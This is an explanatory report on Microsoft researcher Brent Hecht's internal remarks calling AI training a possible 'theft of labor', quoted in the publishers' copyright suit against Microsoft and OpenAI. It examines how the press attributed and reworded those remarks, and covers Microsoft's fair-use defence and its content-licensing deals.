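# Brent Hecht's internal warning at Microsoft about AI training as theft of labor

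## Who is Brent Hecht, and how did his words become public?

Brent Hecht is a computer scientist who leads a research team at Microsoft and holds a post at Northwestern University. He became widely known in September 2026, when a newly unsealed court filing in New York revealed his internal writing about how AI developers gather other people's work. Lawyers for The New York Times and several other publishers had quoted him in their copyright infringement suit against Microsoft and its partner OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Hecht had written that people would come to see the practice as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions" and, in another document, that it was perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history", as Constantin reported in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'* (2026).

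### Hecht's position

Hecht joined Microsoft in 2019 as Director of Applied Science in Experiences + Devices, the division that then covered Windows and Office, and became a Partner in 2023, according to the dates in his *Curriculum Vitae*. He had spent a summer at Microsoft Research in 2010 as a doctoral student. He received his doctorate in computer science from Northwestern in 2013, after a master's degree in geography, then taught at the University of Minnesota and returned to Northwestern in 2016.

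Hecht's field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how computers affect them. He lists 77 refereed papers. Many are about Wikipedia, while others that he wrote with colleagues examine how differently people read the same emoji and the accidents that happen when drivers trust their navigation systems too much. A smaller group, some of it written after he joined Microsoft, concerns how much technology companies gain from material that people produce without pay. He had therefore been publishing for years, under his own name, on questions related to his warning about a theft of labor, and Microsoft hired and later promoted him during that time.

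According to his Microsoft profile page, Brent Hecht's team works on AI for productivity, which mostly means office work. This includes systems that help teams, systems that pursue a goal the user has set, and private ways of fine-tuning, or further adjusting, an already trained model. He also co-leads the company's research on the future of work. In January 2025, he advertised on the social network Bluesky for doctoral interns at Microsoft's Office of Applied Research who could build working systems and start almost immediately. None of this work gives him authority over which texts Microsoft or OpenAI collect to train a large model.

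Hecht's job title has caused some confusion. "Director" in an American company is a staff rank unrelated to the board of directors, and "Partner" is a senior grade at Microsoft, below corporate vice president. Koebler (2026), in *'Doom Loop'*, an article for the technology site 404 Media, called him a Microsoft executive. Wilkins (2026), in *Microsoft Director Privately Admitted AI Was the "Largest Theft of Labor in Human History"*, went further and put him among "top AI executives". Constantin was more careful and pointed out that Hecht is a research scientist, neither a board member nor the chief executive. Microsoft has an obvious interest in playing down his importance even more. A spokesperson described his comments as one employee's view, with no standing as legal analysis or company policy, according to Colliander (2026), in *Microsoftchef internt*, a Swedish report that relays The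 Washington Post. The company has a point about his rank, at least, but Hecht knew the research on who produces the web's content and who profits from it about as well as anyone at Microsoft could have.

Hecht still has a limited role at Northwestern University. Its *Faculty Directory* lists him as an associate professor of computer science and of communication studies, while Microsoft calls him an affiliate associate professor. On Bluesky, Hecht writes, "Still kinda an associate professor at Northwestern too."

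### How a language model learns from text

Hecht was writing about the training of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. An LLM is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The numbers inside it start out random, so its first predictions are worthless. A training program then feeds it real text, compares each prediction with the word the human writer used, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After enough rounds of this, over more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, the model can continue a sentence on almost any subject, answer questions, and write a passable news story.

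That text, the training data, comes largely from the web. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, collects the raw material. A script then strips out the menus and code and keeps the prose. Both steps make copies, which is why copyright law is relevant. OpenAI built a collection called WebText for its early model GPT-2, expanded it for later models, and from GPT-3 onward also drew on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The marketing news site PPC Land gives the details in its long account of the court filings, *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI also obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles, nearly everything the paper published between January 1987 and June 2007. The licence for that collection allowed only non-commercial education, research and technology development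 in linguistics.

The process doesn't require anyone to contact or pay the people who wrote the text. Some developers have chosen to buy licences, but the training works just as well without a licence.

The finished model contains the adjusted numbers rather than a library of articles, though it can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of this, PPC Land reports, and the publishers' own experts found similar rates. This is strong evidence for OpenAI on word-for-word copying, but it doesn't address the rest of the complaint, which alleges that the companies copied whole archives for training and then built products that answer the questions readers used to bring to news sites.

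### The lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner since 2019, and the publishers suing it allege that it did more than provide money. One of their allegations is that from 2019 to 2022 it supplied OpenAI with a copy of the index behind its search engine, Bing, under the code name Project Taxi. *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the Bing index* (2026) summarizes this claim and labels it an "allegation". It is an entry on PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases and grades each item by the kind of source behind it.

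Other publishers sued after the Times, including The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, which runs Mother Jones and Reveal. Eight regional papers, including the New York Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, sued together. They are owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital, according to the legal news service Law360. Ziff Davis, whose sites include CNET and PCMag, sued in April 2025. The cover of OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) lists five case numbers, one from 2023, three from 2024 and one from 2025.

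US courts can assign similar suits to a single judge for pretrial proceedings, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. Under it, all five news cases went to Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court for the Southern District of New York, in Manhattan, who also has book authors' suits against the same companies. In March 2025 Stein dismissed some of the Times's claims but let its main infringement claims go ahead. PPC Land reports that the publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works, including 6,030,928 Times articles, the oldest from 1928.

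OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their copying was fair use. US law allows some copying of protected works without the owner's permission under the fair use rule, but a defendant must show that the rule applies. Judges decide case by case, weighing four factors that include the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling on a claim without a trial. A party seeking one argues that no important fact is in real dispute, so the judge only has to apply the law. Opposing sides commonly ask at the same time, each arguing that the undisputed facts favour it, and the judge can deny every request and send the case to a jury.

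Because they needed undisputed facts, the Times and the Daily News group left out every article whose copying the companies could plausibly contest. According to PPC Land, they seek judgment only on articles where 80 percent of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of sixteen words. They would leave the rest to a jury. Stein had still not ruled in early November, as Rijo noted in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

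The publishers quoted Hecht in their combined summary judgment brief, filed on 4 September. His two phrases appear at the very beginning of the 92-page document.

### From Microsoft's files to the front page

Hecht's words became public through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and can question its witnesses under oath. Discovery can cover much more than a research director's work documents. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles it in this case, ordered OpenAI to produce those 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with users' identities removed. She rejected OpenAI's offer to search for the conversations that involved the publishers and produce only those, and Stein upheld her decision, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March 2026, Wang made the company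 hand over parts of its president's private diary and 88 million more output logs, as described in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Hecht wrote his two phrases in the course of his work, with no lawyer questioning him. They are probably a better guide to what he thought at the time than testimony would be, and he had no particular reason to choose a word like "theft" with a court in mind. The publishers' lawyers also quoted sworn testimony, including that of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Wilkins opened his report with a joke about the threat of perjury making people say the quiet part out loud, which fits that testimony but not Hecht's phrases.

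Companies usually hand over such papers on condition that they stay confidential. When a lawyer wants to quote one in a brief, the court gets a complete version under seal, for the judge and the lawyers in the case, and a public version with the confidential passages blacked out, or redacted. American courts presume that the public may read what a judge relies on, so a company that wants to keep the redactions has to justify them. If it fails, or stops trying, a fuller version goes on the public docket, and people then call the document unsealed.

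Stein set the sealing rules on the day the motions came in, in an order both sides had agreed to, according to *Judge Stein issues stipulated sealing order as briefing for summary judgment commences* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. The first public version of the brief redacted traffic figures, revenue comparisons and executives' internal comments, PPC Land noted at the time. The publishers accused the companies of five kinds of copying, and the fifth was also redacted. In a later public version, the lawyers refer openly to the companies "trading" the articles, which is presumably the fifth kind. Koebler reports that Microsoft and OpenAI requested the secrecy, and Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the publishers, has complained that the two companies fought for it throughout the case, according to Colliander.

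The fuller version appeared on Thursday 17 September 2026, and Jason Kint spotted it. Kint is the chief executive of Digital Content Next, a trade body for digital media companies, and he reads the filings in these cases closely and comments on them publicly. On 4 September he had commented on the first batch within hours, and was unimpressed by OpenAI's motion. He posted the new passages on X and Bluesky. By Constantin's count, the Financial Times, The Washington Post, The New York Times and 404 Media all published stories the same day. Law360, a legal news outlet, followed soon after with *'Astonishing Theft'*.

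Almost everyone in that chain had a stake in the dispute. Kint represents publishers. The New York Times is a plaintiff, and The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, as Colliander mentions. Constantin, who writes for the technology site The Next Web, told her readers that the plaintiffs were her publication's direct peers. Nobody has suggested that any of them misquoted Hecht, but the publishers' lawyers selected the passages from his documents to help them win a motion.

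The September version of the brief was still partly redacted, although several of the reports call it "unredacted". *The 'largest theft of labor in human history'* (2026), in The Freelance, the London magazine of the National Union of Journalists' freelance branch, more accurately describes the brief as having been available before in a more heavily redacted form. The publishers filed another public version on 16 October. According to PayAuthors, black bars still hid three whole pages, the number of web pages that Microsoft had crawled for OpenAI, and the price that OpenAI paid for the Bing index. A week later the publishers filed their 76-page reply to the companies' own motions, again with redactions in the public copy and the full text under seal, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

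## What exactly did he write, and when?

Reporters have attributed six remarks to Hecht, though probably not all of them are his. The publishers' lawyers took the words from internal Microsoft documents and worked them into their own sentences in a brief, which reporters copied. This report takes its wording from those press reports, so it is two steps removed from what Hecht wrote. The public has seen one remark as a full sentence, but only seven words of the most famous one.

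The Wall Street Journal puts one of the documents soon after the Times sued in December 2023. The rest seem to have no published date.

### "An astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions"

These six words end a 24-word sentence. Hecht predicted that millions of people worldwide would "soon consider" it a theft that large models were "'hoovering up' all their work". Sarah Scire of Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news business, printed the whole sentence and attributed it to Hecht. The Corvallis Advocate, in Oregon, also ran her article, as *Court Documents Show Microsoft and Open AI Know They're Killing the News* (2026). Koebler printed the same sentence but credited it to an internal Microsoft document without naming the writer.

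The main verb is "consider", and it describes what the public will do, so the sentence is a forecast of how people will react. Someone can predict that voters will consider a new tax unfair while thinking it reasonable themselves. If the press had only this sentence, nobody could tell what Hecht himself thought of the practice.

Both Scire and Koebler also quote a follow-up: "Almost no one intended for content they created to be used in this fashion". Hecht added that these people aren't paid for the use either. Here he is speaking for himself, and he states both points as facts. They are the two facts that would make the accusation of theft sound fair. The most natural reading is that he was warning colleagues about public anger and thought people would have good reason to be angry, which is not the same as declaring that Microsoft had stolen something.

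Several reporters turned Hecht's prediction into a verdict. Moren (2026), in *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns*, quotes Ashley Belanger of Ars Technica, who wrote that Hecht had warned that scraping news for AI training "was" an astonishing theft. Her version is also too narrow, because Hecht wrote about "all their work" and about millions of people, most of whom have never published a news story. Wilkins went furthest, writing that top AI executives had admitted that training AI models "required" the theft, although Hecht's 24 words don't mention what training requires.

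The technology site TechSpot was more accurate. In its *Microsoft exec says AI training might be the "largest labor theft in* (2026), Daniel Sims wrote that Hecht "predicted" people would see the models this way, which is what the sentence supports.

### "Largest theft of labor in human history"

The public has only seven words from the second document. Constantin, who quoted from the filing itself, says clearly that this phrase comes from a different document than the first. The press does not seem to have published the full sentence, so its beginning, subject and verb are missing.

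Most of the careful reports put a hedge before the quoted phrase. Constantin and Belanger use "perhaps", as does Katz (2026) in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’ in Unsealed*, a report for the entertainment trade site TheWrap. Law360 uses "potentially", and Sims uses "could be". All of them leave the hedge outside the quotation marks, so we don't know what hedging word Hecht used, if any. He very likely did use one, because the publishers' lawyers wanted the line to sound as bad as possible for Microsoft and had no reason to soften it themselves.

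How much Hecht was hedging depends on the words missing from the published quotation. If he wrote "This is perhaps the largest theft of labor in human history," he was calling it a theft and was unsure only whether it was the largest. If he wrote "People could come to see this as the largest theft," he was predicting how others might see it, as in the first remark, without calling it a theft himself. Either wording would fit what reporters have printed.

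A third possibility is that Hecht put his remark as a question (is this perhaps the largest theft of labor in human history?). In *Microsoft Exec Warned AI Web Scraping Makes A Mockery Of Fair Use*, Harper (2026), who writes for the computer hardware site HotHardware, reported that Microsoft employees "debated" whether OpenAI was committing the largest theft of labor in history, but named no second participant. If Hecht did ask a question, one reporter could fairly describe it as hedged and another as something staff were asking themselves. This is a guess, but it would explain the difference between the reports.

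Because the subject of the sentence is missing, reporters have also had to decide what the theft was. Constantin wrote that Hecht was describing AI training, and Sims that he was describing generative AI. Wilkins took it to be "the AI buildout", and Katz the alleged copying. Dent (2026), in *Microsoft executive called OpenAI's web scraping the 'largest theft of labor in*, took it to be OpenAI's scraping in particular, which leaves Microsoft out. Copying web pages, training a model on the copies, and selling a product that uses the model to answer questions are different acts, and a person might object to the last without minding the first. Although the first document is a different one, it was about "large models" in general, which counts a little against Dent's version.

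### "A complete mockery of the idea of 'fair use'"

Wilkins prints enough of the brief to show which words the lawyers were quoting. They wrote that a win for the defendants on this point "would" arguably "make a complete mockery of the idea of 'fair use'", and credited the thought to the Microsoft executive they had already quoted, who is Hecht according to Wilkins, Belanger and Sims. Only the quoted words are his, and the lawyers wrote the part about the defendants winning.

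So the press doesn't know what Hecht said would make a mockery of fair use. Belanger took it to be a plan to scrape news widely. Sims, staying closer to the brief, wrote that winning the lawsuit might require making a mockery of fair use. If Hecht wrote the document before December 2023, he can't have been writing about the Times's lawsuit, which hadn't been filed. The lawyers' paraphrase is reasonable if he was writing about the general claim that training on other people's work is fair use, but not if he was writing about some narrower practice.

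"Arguably" has a similar problem, because the quotation marks in Wilkins's copy don't pair up and the word falls just outside the quoted phrase. Like "perhaps", it is probably Hecht's, since a lawyer arguing for summary judgment wouldn't add a word that weakens the best quotation. Belanger's summary omits both "arguably" and "would", which makes it much firmer.

Even in its strongest reading, the remark isn't necessarily a prediction that Microsoft would lose. A person can expect judges to allow something and still believe that allowing it makes the rule meaningless. Microsoft answered that Hecht was giving one employee's opinion, not a legal analysis. That answer is stronger against this remark than against the others, because fair use is a legal question and Hecht is a computer scientist.

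### The supply chain remarks

The other three remarks use business language. Each describes the people who write and publish as suppliers to the AI industry and expresses worry about what happens to them.

Koebler has the only one of the three quotations that reporters have not credited to anyone other than Hecht. He quotes Hecht on LLMs that take content with no means of passing money "down the supply chain", which Hecht wrote "necessarily threatens" the livelihoods of the people who make it. Koebler's lead-in says the models "steal" the content, but that word is outside the quotation marks, and there is no sign that Hecht used it here. In Koebler's article, a "which" in square brackets joins the two halves of the quotation, so either he or the lawyers adjusted the grammar.

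This remark has had much less attention than the two about theft, but it is probably a better guide to his thinking. Hecht attributed the threat to the lack of any way to pass money back, which suggests he would have expected much less harm with a working payment system. He also wrote that the harm follows "necessarily", with no "perhaps", so he was apparently more willing to commit himself on the economics than on the word "theft".

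In the longer "doom loop" passage, the writer told colleagues that "our AI content strategy" had started a loop that would damage both Microsoft's models and the whole web. The worry was that AI products weaken the sites they learn from and then get worse as a result. The writer added that it was very unusual for a finished product to threaten "the economic foundations of its essential suppliers", but "that is the situation we have created". This passage blames Microsoft more directly than any other in the reports, since the writer says "our" and "we", while Hecht's 24-word sentence is about large models in general.

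Whether Hecht wrote it is less certain. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Director Admitted in Internal Document That AI Is Creating a "Doom*, names him as the author of the document. Constantin, Koebler and Scire credit it only to an internal Microsoft document, although all three name Hecht elsewhere in their articles. In AV Club's *Microsoft execs admit AI news is unleashing a "doom loop" on journalism* (2026), William Hughes attributes it to an unnamed Microsoft executive. These accounts are compatible, since Hecht could have written the internal document, and the talk of a supply chain matches a remark that Koebler attributes to him. Hecht probably did write it, but only one of these reports names him as the author.

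The reporters can't even agree on the punctuation. Koebler and Hughes print a colon in the middle of the passage, after the words about the entire web, followed by a capital letter. Scire and Landymore print a full stop. It makes no difference to the meaning, but all four were quoting the same brief, and it is a fair warning about how much weight to put on a single word in any one report. (A colon followed by a capital is also how people often write the bold opening line of a paragraph in a memo. That might be what it was.)

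The evidence points away from Hecht as the source of the last remark, "LLMs are a product that destroys its supply chain." Harper attributes it to internal memos that Hecht wrote, but Scire attributes it to a separate policy document, and Koebler to a Microsoft policy document. Hughes again attributes it to an unnamed executive. Koebler quotes it after a line about AI disrupting the jobs of "the very people who generated the data", joining the two with an ellipsis as if they came from one text. Scire treats them as coming from different sources.

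Koebler and Scire quote much more of the brief than Harper does, and they agree that this was a policy document, so their attribution is safer. On the published evidence, the line shouldn't be attributed to Hecht, though he could have helped write the document, or someone on the policy team could have picked up his way of talking about suppliers.

### Remarks that belong to OpenAI staff

Some of the best-known lines in the brief come from OpenAI, and reports sometimes confuse them with Hecht's. One is that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products. Wilkins attributes this to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, almost certainly by mistake. Katz, Scire and Harper attribute it to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Katz focuses both his headline and his opening sentence on Turley. Sims doesn't name the source but describes an OpenAI executive involved in developing ChatGPT, which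 fits Turley better than Brockman.

He also seems to have combined quotations from two documents. His article follows "existential threat" immediately with the statement that the products are "largely substitutive, period". Harper dates the "substitutive" statement to a memo Turley wrote in February 2023 and "existential threat" to a memo from June of that year.

Harper's account of the February memo also includes Turley's prediction that users won't click on source links, however prominently ChatGPT shows them. Koebler attributes nearly the same words to an OpenAI software engineer's sworn testimony. Both accounts could be right if a lawyer read the memo to the engineer at a deposition, but neither article explains the discrepancy.

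These mistakes don't affect what Hecht wrote, but they are a good reason not to rely on a single report for any attribution. In the first two days of coverage, reporters were working quickly through 92 pages and easily mixed up names.

### Dates, documents and readers

The table sets out who credits Hecht with each remark. "None found" means that the published reports seem to contain no date.

| Remark | Credited to Hecht by | Credited otherwise by | Date |
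|---|---|---|---|
| "astonishing theft" | Constantin, Katz, The Corvallis Advocate | Koebler and Harper (an internal document) | None found |
| "largest theft of labor" | Constantin, Katz, Wilkins | Harper (a debate among staff) | None found |
| "complete mockery" | Moren, quoting Ars Technica; TechSpot; Wilkins | Nobody | None found |
| Value "down the supply chain" | Koebler | Nobody | None found |
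| "doom loop" | Landymore | Constantin, Koebler and The Corvallis Advocate (a document); AV Club (an unnamed executive) | Soon after December 2023, according to The Wall Street Journal |
| "destroys its supply chain" | Harper | Koebler and The Corvallis Advocate (a policy document); AV Club (an unnamed executive) | None found |

Hecht joined Microsoft in 2019 and the publishers filed their brief in September 2026, so he wrote the remarks it cites between those dates. The wording of the first remark may narrow its date a little. Hecht expected that millions of people would "soon" consider the practice a theft, which is an odd thing to forecast once people are already saying it loudly, and by the end of 2023 the Times had gone to court over it. A date in 2022 or 2023 therefore seems more likely than a later one, but the evidence is weak because it rests on one word.

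It would be useful to know when Hecht wrote the warning. In 2022, it would have reached Microsoft before most of the products that the publishers complain about, when the company could still have changed its plans easily. By 2025, he would have been commenting on a dispute that was already well known in the industry.

Once the Times had sued, anyone at Microsoft who wrote about AI and publishers had reason to think that opposing lawyers might one day read it. If The Wall Street Journal's date is right, whoever wrote the "doom loop" passage did so after the suit was filed. Writing it despite that risk makes the passage more striking, but the risk also makes it a little less like private talk. Nobody has published the dates of the two theft remarks, so it is unclear whether the same is true of them.

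The dates missing from news reports on Hecht's documents may well be in the brief or its exhibits. Harper's months for the Turley memos must have come from somewhere, and reporters with a few hours to write a story had little reason to date each quotation.

Some of the coverage also made the remarks look newer than they are. The publishers asked for judgment on 4 September, the date on MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026). Hughes wrote on 17 September that the lawyers had filed their request "earlier today", and Katz described the document as filed that Thursday, but only the fuller public copy was new. Law360's summary gives a better sense of the timescale, as it describes staff at the two companies acknowledging "for years" that their tools would probably replace publishers.

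Reporters describe the papers as "documents" or, in Harper's case, "memos". Either word could mean an email, a slide deck, a strategy paper or an unfinished draft. If Constantin is right that the theft phrases come from two documents, and Belanger is right that the fair use remark comes from another, then Hecht wrote at least three, which suggests he came back to the concern.

Nobody has reported who received Hecht's warnings. As Katz explains, the publishers want to use them to show that the companies knew their products would compete with journalism. For that purpose, the recipients matter nearly as much as the wording. A paper sent to Nadella would be some evidence of what Microsoft's leaders knew, while a note to Hecht's own research team would mostly be evidence of what Hecht thought.

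### From the brief to the headlines

Several headlines used the verb "admit". Wilkins wrote that a director "Privately Admitted" the theft, Landymore used the same verb, and AV Club wrote that Microsoft executives "admit" to the doom loop. "Warned" would have been more accurate for Hecht, because people usually admit to something they have done, and his job didn't give him control over which texts the companies collected. He was criticizing a practice from inside one of the companies that benefited from it. "Admitted" fits the doom loop passage somewhat better, because the writer says "we" there.

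"Called" is milder but still too strong. In Dent's headline, an executive "called" OpenAI's scraping the largest theft of labor, and in Constantin's, a scientist "called" AI training the same thing, although her article restores the "perhaps" in its first paragraph. Hale's (2026) headline, *Microsoft exec said AI scraping was ‘the largest theft of labor in*, also omits the hedge. The TechSpot headline, which uses "might be", is closer to the evidence than any of these.

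Some coverage also attributed the phrase to more than one person. *OpenAI and Microsoft quotes on AI threaten news copyright defense, media outlets* (2026), published by Pakistan's The News International, says in a subheading that "tech executives" privately called data scraping the largest theft of labor. The reports that name anyone for that phrase name Hecht. By October, the union magazine The Freelance told readers "for the record" that the scraping of words and images is the largest theft of labor in history, and that this is Hecht's view. That may be his view, but the magazine was relying on the same seven words as everyone else.

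The publishers' lawyers had already selected from Hecht's writing before any reporter saw the brief. They put two phrases from different documents side by side at the top of their argument, where they read like a single thought. If Hecht also wrote about why training might be lawful, or about the good the models could do, the publishers had no reason to quote it. Koebler reminds readers that the Times's lawyers wrote the filing. Some of the outlets that repeated the extracts, including the Times, also had a stake in the dispute.

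The publishers' side was also already using this language. In early September, while the most damaging passages of the brief were still redacted, Loevy + Loevy, a law firm opposing the two companies, accused them of defending "a massive theft of human labor and creativity". Its lawyers may have had Hecht's phrase in mind but been unable to quote it, or they may have chosen the same words independently, as many critics of AI have. Either way, they had an obvious reason to want a Microsoft director on record using language so close to their own.

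Microsoft's response is some evidence that the extracts are fair. The company has the complete documents and could have told reporters that the lawyers had twisted Hecht's meaning. In the statement it emailed to Scire, it didn't make that complaint but disowned the comments as one employee's perspective, which would be odd if he never meant what the lawyers say he meant. Outright misquotation is therefore unlikely, but the rest of the second sentence is still unknown.

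## What did Microsoft say and do about paying content creators?

Microsoft paid some publishers for their work while telling regulators and judges that it didn't have to pay for training. Most of the payments came after the Times sued in December 2023, and so did the "doom loop" passage. *Tech Companies' Staff Knew Their AI Tools Posed 'Existential Threat' to Publishers* (Bruell, 2026, in The Wall Street Journal) dates the passage and names Hecht as its writer. This makes his authorship a good deal more likely than it seemed from Landymore's article alone, since Landymore published two days after Bruell and may have taken the name from her.

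### What Microsoft was building, and how it defended it

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, the year Hecht joined. GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines of code, was the partnership's first big product to cause a fight over unpaid work. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released a preview in June 2021, and programmers whose public code had gone into the training data sued in November 2022. If Hecht was writing around then, he could easily have predicted that millions of other people would soon feel the same way.

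In January 2023, Microsoft announced a further investment of several billion dollars in OpenAI. The following month, it launched a new version of Bing that used an OpenAI model to answer questions in full sentences, with links to its sources. In March it announced Copilot for Office, a product of the division Hecht had joined, and in November it renamed Bing's chatbot Copilot as well.

Microsoft had publicly discussed paying publishers before the "doom loop" document came to light. In March 2023, nine months before the Times sued, Yusuf Mehdi, the executive in charge of marketing the new Bing, wrote that Microsoft was exploring placing ads in the chatbot's answers and sharing the revenue with partners whose content had contributed. But the company was only considering this, and the payments would have been for content used in answers, not in training.

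Microsoft took a much firmer position on training. When the US Copyright Office asked for views on AI in 2023, the company replied that requiring consent would hold back innovation and that licensing on the necessary scale wasn't feasible. According to Windows Central, it also described itself as the provider of a tool that users had to use lawfully, and said it was taking steps to stop Copilot from infringing. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft had promised to defend its paying business customers if anyone sued them for copyright infringement over Copilot's output, and to cover their losses.

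In March 2024, Microsoft moved to dismiss part of the Times's lawsuit. Its lawyers compared LLMs to the video recorder, which the film industry had tried to stop in the 1980s. The US Supreme Court had ruled for Sony, the maker of the Betamax recorder, partly because people could use the machine in many ways that didn't infringe anyone's rights. Thurrott's *We Need to Discuss Microsoft's Motion to Dismiss* rejects the comparison on the grounds that Sony didn't need to take anyone's programmes to build a Betamax, whereas Copilot couldn't exist without other people's text.

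That difference is real and close to Hecht's own complaint. But it doesn't fully answer the motion, because Microsoft wasn't asking the judge to dismiss the claim about training at that stage. Microsoft was partly arguing about its responsibility for what users do with the product, and the video recorder is a much better comparison for that.

The best-known public defence came from Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business. At the Aspen Ideas Festival that June, CNBC's Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him whether AI companies had "effectively stolen the world's IP", as Hollister reported for The Verge. Suleyman answered that since the 1990s, the "social contract" for content on the open web had been "that it is fair use", and that anyone could copy it. He called such content "freeware", a term for software that its owner gives away.

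Suleyman made an exception for publishers that had told crawlers to stay away, calling their content a grey area for the courts to settle. The blog post *Microsoft's Suleyman on AI Scraping* quotes a report that describes his distinction as one between content people put online and content backed by corporate copyright holders. This distinction is strange, since a blogger's copyright is as valid as a newspaper's. Shortly after the interview, the Center for Investigative Reporting sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had used its work without permission or any offer of payment.

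His answer also conflated the defence of fair use, which doesn't depend on the writer's agreement, with that of a social contract, which would mean that people had agreed, at least tacitly, by posting their work where others could copy it. Hecht had contradicted the second defence when he wrote that almost nobody intended their content for this use. Hecht seems to have the stronger argument, because someone who posted a recipe or a news story in 1998 might well have expected search engines to copy it, but could hardly have agreed to its use in training a chatbot.

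### Other views inside the two companies

The brief has at least one other passage on paying creators, in which a Microsoft researcher told colleagues that compensating them was "in the best interest of my employer, of my country", and of other groups the researcher belonged to. Bruell doesn't name the researcher. It probably isn't Hecht, because she had just named him and given his title, but he is a researcher too and her wording doesn't rule him out.

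The researcher, whoever it was, was telling colleagues that paying creators would be good for Microsoft, presumably because the company needs people to keep producing things worth learning from. That argument is different from an accusation of theft, because a colleague who thought training was legal could still agree with it.

The policy document that Koebler quotes is harder to interpret. It says that generative AI might "significantly disrupt the employment" of the people whose work was used to train the models. The quoted passage predicts an effect on jobs but doesn't propose paying anyone. Unless Hecht wrote the document himself, it shows that people who wrote about policy at Microsoft were also concerned about the suppliers of training data.

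Satya Nadella's contribution was sworn testimony. He described how chatbots give people information on the AI platform "versus needing to go to the underlying source", in words that Landymore takes from the brief. Nadella was describing how people's habits had changed, and in the published extract he doesn't say whether Microsoft owes the source anything. Still, publishers earn money when readers visit them, so if the readers stop coming, someone has to pay in another way or the publisher goes without. (How far the visits actually fell is the subject of the next section.)

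OpenAI staff saw early on that news was valuable for their models. Colliander reports that in a 2020 message, Greg Brockman noted that the models were especially good at predicting the text of news articles. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, wrote that the company was building systems that "substitute for the labor of the people that define the 'culture' of society". Clark left at the end of 2020 and later co-founded Anthropic, so he probably wrote this at least two years before ChatGPT came out. His worry is close to Hecht's, although Clark was writing about replacing people's labor and Hecht about taking it.

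Other OpenAI employees were less troubled. Koebler reports that when someone at the company came up with "a hack to get around nytimes paywall", Brockman replied "ah, nice". Because the Times uses its paywall to charge readers, this episode is hard to explain as a misunderstanding about what writers on the open web had agreed to.

### "Data dignity" at Microsoft

Some people at Microsoft thought people should be paid for their data well before ChatGPT. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, has worked there since the 2000s. In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, he proposed paying people small amounts whenever a computer system uses information they supplied. Glen Weyl, an economist who worked at Microsoft Research, reached a similar view, and in 2018 the two published *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* in the Harvard Business Review.

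Lanier and Weyl's proposal, which they called "data dignity", would give people a right to be paid for the data they produce, just as they are paid for other work. No individual can bargain with a technology company over a few cents' worth of text, so Lanier and Weyl wanted organizations somewhat like trade unions to negotiate for large groups, collect the money and pass it on.

Lanier applied the idea to generative AI in *There Is No A.I.*, an essay for The New Yorker in April 2023. He imagined a user asking a model for an animated film about their children's adventure among talking cats, in a world that looks like an oil painting. A system built on data dignity would identify the painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers who had mattered most to the result, credit them, and perhaps pay them. He proposed paying only those who made an unusual difference to a particular output,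 not everyone whose work had gone into the model.

It is hard to work out which contributors' work influenced a model's output. The direct method is to retrain the model without one person's work and see what changes, but doing that for millions of contributors would take too much computing. Researchers can estimate the effect with less computing, but these estimates get less reliable as models get larger. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Microsoft had advertised for a research intern to help estimate how much particular training examples influence what a model produces, citing possible pay for contributors as one reason for the work.

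This history makes Hecht look less like a lone dissenter. Two prominent colleagues had argued publicly, under their own names, that the people who created the data deserved money. Microsoft tolerated this as research, but an employer can let its scientists publish on fair payment without paying anybody, and data dignity doesn't appear in the company's legal defence. It would also be a mistake to attribute the unnamed researcher's remark to Lanier or Weyl just because the sentiment fits, since others at Microsoft shared it.

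### What Microsoft paid for

Microsoft signed deals from 2024 onward. The table lists the main ones, based on company announcements and, for HarperCollins and People Inc., on what the press and the publisher disclosed.

| Date | Supplier | What Microsoft could use | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Informa, owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis | Academic text and data, to improve its AI systems | More than $10 million at first, then yearly payments from 2025 to 2027 |
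| October 2024 | Reuters, Axel Springer, Hearst Magazines, USA Today Network, Financial Times | News for Copilot Daily, a spoken summary of the day's events | Paid, but the amounts are undisclosed |
| November 2024 | HarperCollins | Selected older non-fiction books, for training | $5,000 a book for three years, split evenly between publisher and author, if the author agreed |
| November 2025 | People Inc. | Magazine content, for Copilot | Payment for each use |
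| February 2026 | Associated Press, Business Insider, Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines, People Inc., USA Today, Vox Media | Articles offered through the Publisher Content Marketplace | Publishers set the terms and receive payment according to use |

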